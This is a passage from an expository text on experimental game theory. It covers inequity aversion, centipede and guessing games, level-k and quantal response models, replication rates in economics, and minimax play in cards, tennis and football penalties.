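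People can care about others and still be rational. Andreoni and Miller ran dictator games in which they varied how much a dollar given away was worth to the recipient. In one version, a token was worth $1 to the dictator but $4 to the other person. This let them treat giving as buying something at different prices and check whether each subject's choices were consistent. Riedl reports that nearly all subjects chose consistently, although only about a quarter were strictly selfish.

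Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, therefore kept rational players and equilibrium, and changed only the preferences. If you receive *x* and one other player receives *y*, your utility in their model is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The first term is your own money. The second is what you lose from being behind, and the third is what you lose from being ahead. At most one of the last two applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with both at zero is selfish. Someone with β at ½ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer player, since the gift costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2. There is no upper limit on α. A person with α at 4 would pay $1 to reduce a richer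 player's earnings by $1.25. (Researchers have since estimated such parameters for language models too.)

To apply this to the ultimatum game, let the total be 1 and the offer be *s*, less than half. If the responder accepts, she gets *s*, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)

If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when *s*(1 + 2α) is at least α, which makes the smallest share she will accept

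α/(1 + 2α)

For a responder with α at 0.75, the threshold is 0.75/2.5, or 30%. If she accepted $2 out of $10, she would be $6 behind, and her utility would be 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5. If she accepted $3, she would be $4 behind, and her utility would be zero, the same as if she rejected the offer. With α at ⅓, the threshold would be 20%. However large α is, the threshold stays below one half, so she never rejects an equal split.

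The proposer's utility from an accepted offer is 1 − *s* − β(1 − 2*s*). If β is below ½, this falls as *s* rises, so a proposer who knows the smallest share the responder will accept offers that. One who doesn't know has to weigh what he saves with a lower offer against the greater risk of rejection. If β is above ½, he offers half. The model can thus explain why people who aren't generous make generous offers, which fits the difference that Forsythe and his colleagues found between the two games. It explains dictators' behavior less well. It predicts that a dictator with β below ½ will give nothing and one with β above ½ will give half, but many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that some people's dislike of being ahead isn't proportional to the size of the gap.

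### Why competition produces selfish results

People who reject unfair offers in bargaining seem to accept very unequal results in markets. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran both kinds of game in all four cities. In the market game, nine proposers each made an offer to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. The proposer who had made it kept the rest, and the other eight got nothing. If everyone wants only money, any winning offer below the full amount gives somebody a reason to bid slightly more, so in equilibrium at least two proposers offer everything. Play reached that outcome in every city within about six rounds. In the ultimatum game, the results differed from the selfish prediction everywhere and also varied from country to country. (Explaining that variation also takes a theory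 of preferences. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted a different utility model to the same data and found that responders on average disliked the proposers' earning money in all four countries.)

Fehr and Schmidt's function also predicts the market result. With more than two players, a person compares their earnings with each of the others' and averages the losses. Suppose there is $10 to divide, the best offer so far is $6, and a proposer with an α of 0.75 and a β of 0.5 is deciding whether to compete.

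- If someone else wins with $6, she gets nothing. She is behind the responder by $6 and behind the winner by $4, so her utility is −0.75 × 10/9, or about −0.83.
- If she wins with $6, she gets $4. She is $2 behind the responder and $4 ahead of each of the eight losers, so her utility is 4 − 0.75 × 2/9 − 0.5 × 32/9, or about 2.06.

Winning is much better, and it remains better at any offer below $10 and for any permitted values of α and β. A larger α makes winning more attractive, because losing leaves her behind two people. Refusing to bid won't make the result equal, since another proposer will win instead. So she bids a little over $6, somebody else bids a little more, and the bidding continues until the responder gets everything. Because the prediction doesn't depend on α and β, it can hold in four countries whose people bargain differently.

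The result is nearly as lopsided when responders compete. Güth, Marchand and Rullière had several responders decide at the same time whether to accept one proposer's offer, then randomly picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to take nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who refuses a low offer prevents inequality only if all the others refuse it too. A single responder with α at zero will accept anything, so the others gain nothing by refusing. Even if all of them have α at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the highest offer they can get by refusing anything less falls from 30% with one responder to about 19% with four.

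### A rival model and a dispute about parameters

Bolton and Ockenfels published a similar theory in 2000. In their model, people care about their own money and their share of the total, but not about how the rest is divided among the others. The two theories are hard to tell apart with two players, but their predictions can differ with three. Suppose you earn $5 and the other two earn either $5 each or $1 and $9. Your share is a third in both cases, so Bolton and Ockenfels predict you'll be indifferent. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, the second case is worse by 2α + 2β, since you are $4 behind one person and $4 ahead of the other.

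A good fit seldom singles out one model. Smith shows this with bids in first-price auctions. Suppose a bidder with value *v* bids *b* and has a chance *G* of winning. In one model, the bidder dislikes risk and maximises √(*v* − *b*) × *G*. In another, the bidder is indifferent to risk but pessimistic, treats a chance of ½ as ¼, and maximises (*v* − *b*) × *G*². The second expression is the square of the first, so the same bid maximises both, and bids alone could not distinguish the two bidders.

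Fehr and Schmidt also wanted to know whether one mixture of people could explain many different games. They assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, and that β is 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. In 2010 Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen these numbers too loosely to support claims about prediction. They argued that the ultimatum data did not determine the distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt had been selective about the evidence they compared with it.

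The derivation above supports the first part of this complaint. Every proposer with β above ½ offers half, so their offers don't show whether β is 0.6 or 0.9. Different values below ½ can also lead to the same offer. If proposers know the distribution of α but not their responder's α, those with a β of 0.25 and those with a β of 0.4 can both do best by offering four-ninths of the money. High values of α are almost as hard to estimate. Raising α from 4 to 10 moves the smallest acceptable share only from 44% to 48%, and hardly any experiments have enough offers in that range to detect the difference. With this much freedom, a theorist can often find some distribution that fits a second game.

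Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism. They said they had meant the distribution as a rough calibration, to find out whether a single set of preferences could account for results that had seemed contradictory, and they denied adjusting it to suit each new experiment. This is a fair defence of the model's qualitative predictions, one of which, about competing proposers, needs no distribution, but a weaker defence of its numerical ones. To test the numerical predictions, a researcher would have to estimate α and β from each person's choices in one game and then predict what the same person does in another.

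### Telling a revision from an excuse

Theorists could have used "they must have cared about fairness" as they used "the stakes were too low", to excuse any failed prediction, by deciding after each experiment how much its subjects cared. Writing the preference down as a function helps because the function rules out some results. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, nobody rejects an offer of half or more, yet Güth and Kocher report that a few responders do reject offers above half. The model also predicts that the smallest acceptable share is the same whether the total is $10 or $10,000, which doesn't agree with the results from India. And because the function contains only payoffs, sealed envelopes and contests for the proposer's role should make no difference, but they do. Researchers could recognise these failures because the model made definite predictions.

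A good revision should also keep what the old theory got right and explain where it fails. The selfish model predicted the market results well, so those results are no evidence that people care about fairness. But a theory of fairness that predicted generous markets would have been false. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts selfish results in games where no single player can prevent inequality, and fairer results in games where one can. An experimenter can tell which kind of game it is before anyone plays.

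The same applies to excuses about the experiment itself. Someone who blames a failed prediction on low stakes or inexperienced subjects should say, before the next experiment, how much money or practice would be enough. Otherwise they can use the same excuse to explain away a second failure.

The most convincing support for a revision comes from a new game in which its prediction differs from the old theory's. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a version of the market with nine proposers in which the responder can accept any offer and the chosen proposer can then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. If a proposer with α at 0.75 and β at 0.5 has offered $9 of the $10, going through with the offer gives her a utility of about −0.11, so she withdraws it. If she has offered $5, her utility is about 2.78, so she lets it stand. A responder who suspects this may turn down $9 and take $5. Players who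 want only money would never withdraw an offer that left them anything, so under the original assumption the extra step changes nothing.

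## Revising the theory of how players reason

Fehr and Schmidt changed the theory's account of what players want, but they still assumed that players reason flawlessly and expect everyone else to do the same. Other economists kept treating money as the payoff and dropped the assumption about reasoning. Two games made that assumption look especially doubtful, because in both, a player who followed the equilibrium would usually have done worse than one who expected others to stray from it.

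### Passing a growing pile of money

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger of two pots of money or pass. Robert Rosenthal devised it in the early 1980s to show how implausible long chains of backward reasoning can be. The name comes from an early version with 100 moves.

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports experiments with much shorter versions. In one, the pots start at 40 and 10 cents, and Ann moves first. If she takes the larger pot, she gets 40 cents, Ben gets 10, and the game ends. If she passes, both pots double and Ben has the same choice. After four passes, the game ends and Ann gets the larger pot. The table shows the results of 281 games.

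| Move | Ann gets | Ben gets | Took when they had the chance | Games ending here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ann takes | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% | 7% |
| 2: Ben takes | $0.20 | $0.80 | 38% | 36% |
| 3: Ann takes | $1.60 | $0.40 | 64% | 37% |
| 4: Ben takes | $0.80 | $3.20 | 75% | 15% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | | 5% |

At the fourth move, Ben gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he should take. Ann can foresee this, so at the third move she should take $1.60 rather than end up with 80 cents. Ben should therefore take 80 cents at the second move, and Ann should take 40 cents at the first. Ann takes at once in every Nash equilibrium of this game, whereas in the ultimatum game any division can be part of some Nash equilibrium.

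Hardly anyone played that way. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) reports that only one of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity, and nine never took. Play was slightly closer to the theory's prediction when the sums were larger. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took immediately in 15% of the high-stakes games. In a later experiment with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, players took immediately more often, but this was still not the norm.

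Most of the passing was profitable. Ann could expect about $1.06 by passing at the first move and taking at her next turn, given how often Ben took at the second move, compared with 40 cents for taking immediately. Ben could expect $1.39 by doing the same at the second move, compared with 80 cents for taking. Even at the third move, Ann averaged $2.18 by passing and $1.60 by taking, because Ben passed a quarter of the time at the fourth. Only Ben's passes at the fourth move clearly lost him money.

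McKelvey and Palfrey at first suggested that a few players were altruists who liked to see the pots grow. A selfish player who thinks the opponent may be an altruist has a reason to pass early and take later. A model with a small share of altruists fitted the data well, but it failed in a new game that Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey reported in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. The two pots began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. Passing left the total unchanged and made the division less equal, so neither generosity nor fairness gave players a reason to pass. The first player still passed on the first move in more than half the games.

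Some of the passing may be due to confusion. *Representation Effects in the Centipede Game* reports that subjects passed more when the payoffs were harder to read.

### Two thirds of the average

In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game, everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a target of two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and guessing more than that makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If nobody guesses above 44.4 either, it cannot exceed 29.6. The limit shrinks by a third at every step, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero.

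First guesses in the experiment Nagel published in 1995 clustered around 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so someone who worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero would have been far off. Zero is the right guess only for a player who is confident that everyone else will reason all the way to zero and that they all expect this of each other.

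Level-k reasoning replaces that confidence with a limited number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and, in the simplest version, guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. (Teo fits the same levels to language models.)

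It's odd to assume that a level-3 player believes everyone else is at exactly level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong changed this in their 2004 cognitive hierarchy model. Players still think they reason further than anyone else, but they expect a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right proportions. The model takes those proportions from a Poisson distribution, which has one parameter, the average number of reasoning steps. If that average is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player also allows for level-2 players and expects an average of 35.9.

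| Level | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Under level-k, each extra step of reasoning moves a player's guess closer to zero, eventually taking it below the winning number in Nagel's experiment. In the cognitive hierarchy, extra steps change the guess less and less, because the player still assumes that some people are guessing at random. A group with these proportions would guess about 33 on average, somewhat below the 37 that Nagel observed. According to Caltech's history of its experimental work, Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted the model to a few dozen guessing-game experiments, with different rules and kinds of people, and got fairly similar values for the average number of steps.

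That evidence is about groups, and individuals are less consistent. In 2015 Georganas, Healy and Weber estimated the same people's levels in two families of games. A person's level in one family did not predict their level in the other. Knowing that Ann reasoned further than Ben in the first family did not help predict which of them would reason further in the second. If a level were a fixed ability, it should have carried over.

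Defenders can reply that a player's level partly reflects what they expect of others. Someone able to reason ten steps ahead should still guess about 25 if the average guess will be 37. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the theory, because to predict Ann's choice in a new game, a researcher would also need to know what she will expect of her opponents, and the model does not provide that.

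### Equilibrium between players who make mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey took a different approach in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, players know how others behave on average but sometimes choose a worse action, and the more it would cost them, the less often they do so. In the usual "logit" version, a player choosing between two actions with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂ picks the first with probability

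exp(λπ₁) / [exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp[−λ(π₁ − π₂)])

The parameter λ measures how precisely a player chooses. At λ = 0, the player chooses between two actions at random, and at high λ the player almost always picks the better one. If payoffs are measured in cents and λ is 0.05, a player picks an action that is 10 cents better 62% of the time, and one that is 50 cents better 92% of the time. In equilibrium, these probabilities must match the ones players used to calculate their expected payoffs. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium.

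This model can explain why Row's own prize matters in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game, where Nash equilibrium implies that it shouldn't. Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top and *q* the probability that Column plays Left. With Row's prize at *x* cents, Top earns Row *xq* − 40 cents more than Bottom on average, and Left earns Column 40 − 80*p* cents more than Right. With λ at 0.05, both of these must hold:

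*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−0.05(*xq* − 40)])

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp[−0.05(40 − 80*p*)])

The solution has no neat formula, but a computer finds it quickly. When *x* is 320, the solution is *p* = 0.82 and *q* = 0.22. At those values, Left earns Column about 25 cents less than Right, so the second equation gives a 22% chance that Column plays Left. Top earns Row about 30 cents more than Bottom, so the first equation gives an 82% chance that Row plays Top.

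The Nash prediction fails here because it requires Column to choose Left exactly 12.5% of the time to keep Row indifferent, even though Column earns the same from Left and Right when Row plays Top half the time. A quantal-response player who is indifferent chooses each action half the time. Column will therefore choose Left less than half the time only if Row plays Top more than half the time, and Row will do that only if Top has a higher expected payoff.

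The next table uses the same λ for all three prizes.

| Row's prize | Top: Nash | Top: quantal | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: quantal | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 82% | 96% | 12.5% | 22% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 36% | 8% | 91% | 64% | 80% |

Quantal response correctly predicts which way Row's choices shift when the prize changes, but understates how much. Changing λ doesn't fix this, since no value brings the predicted share of Top choices above about 85% when the prize is 320 cents. Level-k reasoning does better. A level-1 Row player expects Column to choose at random. With the prize at 320 cents, Top is worth 180 cents on average and Bottom 60, so the player chooses Top. With the prize at 44 cents, Top is worth 42 cents and Bottom still 60, so the player chooses Bottom. A level-2 Column player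 expects these choices and plays Right when the prize is 320 cents and Left when it is 44.

Goeree and Holt's subjects played each game only once. That suits a theory of first impressions better than quantal response, which assumes that players already know how others behave. Experienced players therefore provide a fairer test of quantal response. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses a similar game that subjects played repeatedly with changing partners. Quantal response again predicted the direction of the departures from Nash equilibrium but did not fit perfectly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had earlier rejected the basic version of the theory for such games and improved the fit by adding risk aversion.

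The centipede game shows how errors at one move can change what is best at an earlier one. McKelvey and Palfrey applied quantal response to it in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) and estimated λ at 1.70 per dollar for the four-move version. The calculation starts at the end:

- At the fourth move, taking is worth $1.60 more to Ben than passing, so he takes 94% of the time.
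- At the third, Ann gets $1.60 by taking. Passing earns her 80 cents 94% of the time and $6.40 the other 6%, which averages $1.15. She takes 68% of the time.
- At the second, Ben gets 80 cents by taking and $1.25 on average by passing, so he takes only 32% of the time.
- At the first, passing is worth $1.06 to Ann and taking 40 cents, so she takes 25% of the time.

Because Ann passes by mistake about a third of the time at the third move, passing is the better choice at the first two moves, even if no players are altruists. The predicted rates of taking rise from move to move, as the observed rates do. But they are too high at the first move, where only 7% of players took, and at the last, where 75% did.

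### Whether quantal response can fail

A theory that allows errors might explain anything. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that quantal response with unrestricted errors can fit any pattern of choices in which every action has some chance of being chosen, in any game where players choose once from a finite list.

To see why, treat an error as a random amount that a player mistakenly adds to an action's payoff. Suppose one action pays $1 and another pays $2. The player judges the $2 action correctly, but overvalues the $1 action by $2 nine times out of ten and undervalues it by $18 the tenth time. These errors average zero, yet the player picks the worse action 90% of the time. A researcher who can choose such errors after seeing the data can match any result.

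Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses the theory like that. In practice, researchers assume that the errors for all actions are independent and come from the same distribution. The theory then predicts that a player with two actions will choose the better one more than half the time. This rules out some results, but often not many; in a prisoner's dilemma, it allows any rate of cooperation below 50%. The theory makes much sharper predictions when one value of λ has to fit several versions of a game, as in the matching pennies table.

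The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Haile and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions can have testable consequences, and they recommend comparing related games while holding the errors fixed. They argue that a good fit in a single game is weak evidence for the theory unless the assumptions about errors rule out many possible patterns of play.

The theory has passed one test of this kind. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one person volunteers, but volunteering is costly. Suppose the benefit is four times the cost. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people in larger groups volunteer so much less that the chance of no volunteer rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. Under quantal response, each person has some chance of volunteering by mistake, so in a large enough group it becomes very likely that somebody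 will. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith, groups without a volunteer became steadily rarer as group size rose from three to twelve. If they had instead kept becoming more common as groups became large, no value of λ could have made the theory fit the data.

The evidence on whether λ carries over from one experiment to another is mixed. Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing game in which Nash equilibrium predicts a price of 60 whether competition is strong or weak, but average prices were 68 under strong competition and 121 under weak. To explain the difference, they used a λ estimated from an earlier experiment, so they could not have tuned it to these prices. In the centipede game, however, λ did not carry over even to a longer version. The estimates in McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum are 1.70 for four moves and 0.61 for six, with margins of error that don't come close to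 overlapping. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general reason to expect the same λ to work for different subjects and payment rules. Someone predicting behaviour in a new game may therefore know which way people will depart from equilibrium but not how far.

### How much of behaviour a theory captures

A theory can be wrong in detail and still be the best available, so it helps to know how much better any theory could do. Even a perfect theory of matching pennies could not say which side a given person will show next. In 2019 Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang compared theories of how people play unfamiliar games with predictions by machine learning, and later work with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan developed the comparison into a general measure. A theory's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a crude guess that it delivers:

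(error of crude guess − error of theory) / (error of crude guess − error of best predictor)

The best predictor is usually a machine-learning model trained on many choices. Its accuracy is an estimate of how much of the behaviour is predictable, though the model doesn't explain the behaviour.

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to the largest collection of first-time choices so far. A computer generated 1,208 games, each with two players who chose between two actions. The 4,673 participants, all Americans, each played 20 games online, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games. They received $2 plus up to 50 cents depending on one randomly chosen game. This gave 93,460 choices in 2,416 situations, counting each player's side of a game separately.

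In a 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each action, and tested it on games it had not seen. They reported an average squared error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0875 for predicting a 50–50 split every time. There is probably little room to do better, because with about 39 people per situation, even predicting the true probabilities could give an error of up to 0.0065 by chance.

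| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and misjudged errors | 86% |
| Level-2 reasoning with risk aversion and misjudged errors | 86% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with error rates that vary by game | 96% |
| The same, with levels also varying by game | 97% |

"Misjudged errors" means that players can be wrong about how error-prone their opponents are. The model in the second row, for example, had an error of 0.0218, so it reduced error by 0.0657, which is 82% of the network's reduction of 0.0802.

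Even the 22% for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy, because it measures only how well the predictions rise and fall with the observed shares. Its squared error was 0.1625, worse than predicting 50–50 every time, because it usually predicts that everybody will choose the same action. If 70% of people choose that action, a prediction of 100% is further off than one of 50%.

The two main models, level 2 and quantal response equilibrium, assume quite different beliefs about opponents, but they predict behavior almost equally well across 2,416 situations once both include the same kinds of error and caution. Choosing between them requires games designed so that their predictions differ. The successful models share the idea that people usually respond sensibly to their incentives, with errors. That idea, with a few fixed numbers, captures over four fifths of what the network could predict.

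Most of the remaining gap closes when the error rate can differ between games. Zhu and colleagues had a second neural network set the error rate from each game's payoffs, which brought a level-2 model to 96%. Letting the levels vary between games too added only one percentage point. In this sample, differences between games had more to do with how reliably people found their best choice than with how many steps they reasoned. These results are averages over many people, so they don't settle whether a given person's level is stable, the issue Georganas, Healy and Weber raised.

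A theory that contains a neural network explains little, so Zhu and colleagues looked for features of a game that predict how often players make errors. People made fewer errors when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They made more when the game took more steps of reasoning or offered the two players very different sums. The researchers combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In games that scored higher on the index, people took longer and were less sure of their choices. But the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about a twentieth of the variation in either.

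The study also leaves out the conditions under which equilibrium has predicted behavior best. Its subjects got no feedback, so they could not learn as Smith's traders did over several trading days. And the researchers excluded every game without an equilibrium in single actions, so the 1,208 games do not include matching pennies.

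## Checking results by replication and outside the laboratory

A laboratory result may be a fluke that won't appear again when other researchers repeat the experiment. Or it may appear reliably, but only among students playing an unfamiliar game for small sums. Economists therefore check whether a result replicates, meaning that repeated experiments find it again, and whether it has external validity, meaning that it also holds for other people and settings.

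### Repeating 18 experiments

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, made the first systematic attempt to find out how often economics experiments replicate. To avoid selecting papers by preference, they started with every laboratory paper published in two leading journals from 2011 to 2014 that compared groups of subjects under different conditions. They dropped a handful, such as one that already contained its own replication, which left 18. From each paper they took the most important statistically significant finding. When several seemed equally important, they followed fixed rules, the last of which was to choose at random.

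The replicators published their plans in advance, sent them to the original authors to check, and made each sample large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. If *z* is the original effect divided by its standard error, the new sample has to be (3.242/*z*)² times as large as the old one. A finding that had barely reached significance, with *z* at 2, needed about 2.6 times as many subjects.

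Eleven of the 18 findings (61%) replicated, meaning that the new experiment also found a significant effect in the same direction. If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 92% should have replicated. The new effects were on average 66% as large as the originals. Some shrinkage is normal, because an estimate that happens to be too high is more likely to reach significance and get published.

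The shrinkage may also explain part of why only 61% of the findings replicated. Suppose every original effect was real but only 66% as large as reported. A sample with a 90% chance of detecting the reported effect would then detect the true one only about 57% of the time, so nearly half the replications would fail. This can't be the whole explanation, since four of the new effects were close to zero. The original *p*-values partly predicted which findings would replicate. Of the eight findings with a *p*-value below 0.01, only one failed to replicate.

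The 61% replication rate doesn't apply directly to much of the work on equilibrium, because Camerer and colleagues left out experiments that compare behaviour with a theoretical prediction rather than with another group's behaviour. The best-known results of that kind, such as rejections in the ultimatum game, are better established because dozens of researchers have reproduced them.

### Whether stricter rules explain the gap with psychology

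Gneezy attributes the gap between this 61% and psychology's 36% to economists' stricter rules. The psychology figure comes from a 2015 project that repeated 100 studies, 97 of which had positive findings. Camerer and colleagues also suggested that paying subjects, not deceiving them, and the custom of publishing instructions and data may help, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from 18 studies. The 95% confidence interval around their 61% runs from 36% to 86%, so the true rate for economics could be hardly better than psychology's.

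The two projects also tested different kinds of finding. Many of the psychology studies tested interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, such as an insult that angers men more than women. Interactions are harder to detect than simple effects and replicated less often in the psychology project. Camerer and colleagues excluded two economics papers for focusing on interactions.

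Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a statistical model on 131 replications from both fields. Its predictions of whether a finding would replicate were correct about 70% of the time. Sample size, effect size and whether the finding was an interaction effect were more useful than the field labels, and removing those labels made almost no difference. This is some evidence against a special advantage for economics, but the model still had information about how subjects were paid, so it could have captured any effect of payment on reliability without the labels.

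More recent data cast doubt on whether the gap exists. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

| Project | Field | Papers or findings | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 project | Psychology | 97 | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues | Economics, laboratory only | 18 | 61% |
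| Tyner and colleagues | Economics, all methods | 24 | 42.5% |
| Tyner and colleagues | Psychology | 58 | 49% |

Economics did slightly worse than psychology this time, though the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Since the economics papers weren't all laboratory experiments, we can learn little from the result about induced values or the ban on deception. It does undermine the idea that economists are generally more reliable. In *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no robust association between field and replication rate.

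The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their data and got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026) writes in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict under any of these criteria.

So the strict rules may help, but comparing fields is a poor way to find out. A better test would be to run the same experiments with and without payment or deception, randomly assigning subjects to the versions. Similar work suggests that small design choices matter a great deal. List describes a 2023 study by Huber and colleagues, who had many research teams design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned thousands of people to the designs. The true effect seemed to vary between designs by about 1.6 times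 the average sampling error, which repeating a single design exactly would not reveal.

### Being unpredictable at cards

Game theory's predictions about mixed strategies are unusually well suited to testing outside the laboratory as well as in it. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent can exploit a player whose choices follow a pattern. In equilibrium, a player must therefore make each choice in the right proportion and independently of earlier choices. Economists call the prediction that people play this way the minimax hypothesis, because such a mixture minimises the most that an opponent can win.

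In 1987 Barry O'Neill tested minimax theory with a card game. Each player shows a Joker, Ace, Two or Three. Row wins if both show Jokers, or if they show two different number cards, and Column wins otherwise. If Column shows the Joker with probability *q* and divides the rest equally among the number cards, Row wins with probability *q* by showing the Joker and 2(1 − *q*)/3 by showing any number card. These probabilities are equal when *q* is 40%. By a similar calculation, Row should also show the Joker 40% of the time, and Row should win 40% of the rounds.

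The game avoids two familiar problems. A round can only be won or lost, so the prediction doesn't depend on subjects' attitudes to risk. And because the players can't gain jointly, keeping the same partner gives them no reason to cooperate, unlike in the Flood–Dresher game.

O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each for small change. Row players showed the Joker about 36% of the time and won 41% of the rounds. Column players showed it about 43% of the time. O'Neill considered this a success for the theory.

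The winning rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any sensible play would put it near 40%. Row would have won 44% of the rounds if both players had shown all four cards equally often. The shares of Jokers missed the prediction by more than chance would usually explain, since independent choices over 2,625 rounds would rarely produce a share more than two percentage points away from it.

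Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the data and found a more basic failure. Players' choices depended on their own earlier choices and, for several players, on their opponents' as well. A player who believed that the opponent was mixing independently would have no reason to look at past rounds, so Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players did not believe their opponents were playing minimax. Play did not get closer to minimax with experience. Foster notes that in later experiments, too, averages are often near equilibrium while individuals depart from it.

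### Serves and penalties

Perhaps students are just bad at being unpredictable. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied professional tennis players, who have practised it for years and have a lot of money at stake. A server chooses whether to aim left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate the choice. Walker and Wooders could test for equilibrium without observing the payoffs, because a server who is mixing in equilibrium must win equally often in both directions. Otherwise the server would do better by serving more to the side that wins more often.

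"Minimax Play at Wimbledon" examined ten important tennis matches and tested each combination of server and side of the court separately, which gave 40 tests. Only one showed a significant difference at the 5% level between the server's win rates on serves to the left and to the right, and chance alone should produce about two. But the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random. People in laboratories also tend to switch too often, and to a greater degree than the professionals did.

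Each test covered only about 75 serves, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Wooders later studied the question again with Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page, using nearly half a million serves. Men's winning rates were very close to the theory's predictions and women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

Football penalties allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can see which way the kicker and the goalkeeper went. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected data on 1,417 penalties for a 2003 paper. Most kickers shoot more naturally to one side, which the table calls the strong side. The table shows how often they scored.

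| | Keeper dives to strong side | Keeper dives to weak side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to strong side** | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| **Kick to weak side** | 95.0% | 58.3% |

Let *p* be the probability that the kicker chooses the strong side. The keeper is indifferent between the two dives when

69.9*p* + 95.0(1 − *p*) = 92.9*p* + 58.3(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 61%. The kickers chose that side 60% of the time. The same calculation for the keepers gives 58%, and they dived that way 58% of the time.

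This is a striking fit, but it pools many players, and O'Neill's averages were also close to the prediction, so the individual results matter more. Palacios-Huerta examined 42 kickers and keepers with at least 30 penalties each. Nearly all had similar success rates on both sides, and their choices showed no sign of depending on earlier ones.

The professionals have more practice and more at stake than O'Neill's students, and predictable players are less likely to become professionals. To find out whether the professionals have a general skill, researchers had to test them outside the stadium.

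In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had Spanish professional footballers play O'Neill's card game and a simpler game modelled on penalties. They reported that the footballers played close to minimax in both, while students did not. Steven Levitt, List and David Reiley then ran a similar experiment with American professional footballers, world-class poker players, bridge professionals and students, and none of the four groups played close to minimax. Levitt and his colleagues concluded that the professionals couldn't transfer their skill to an unfamiliar task.

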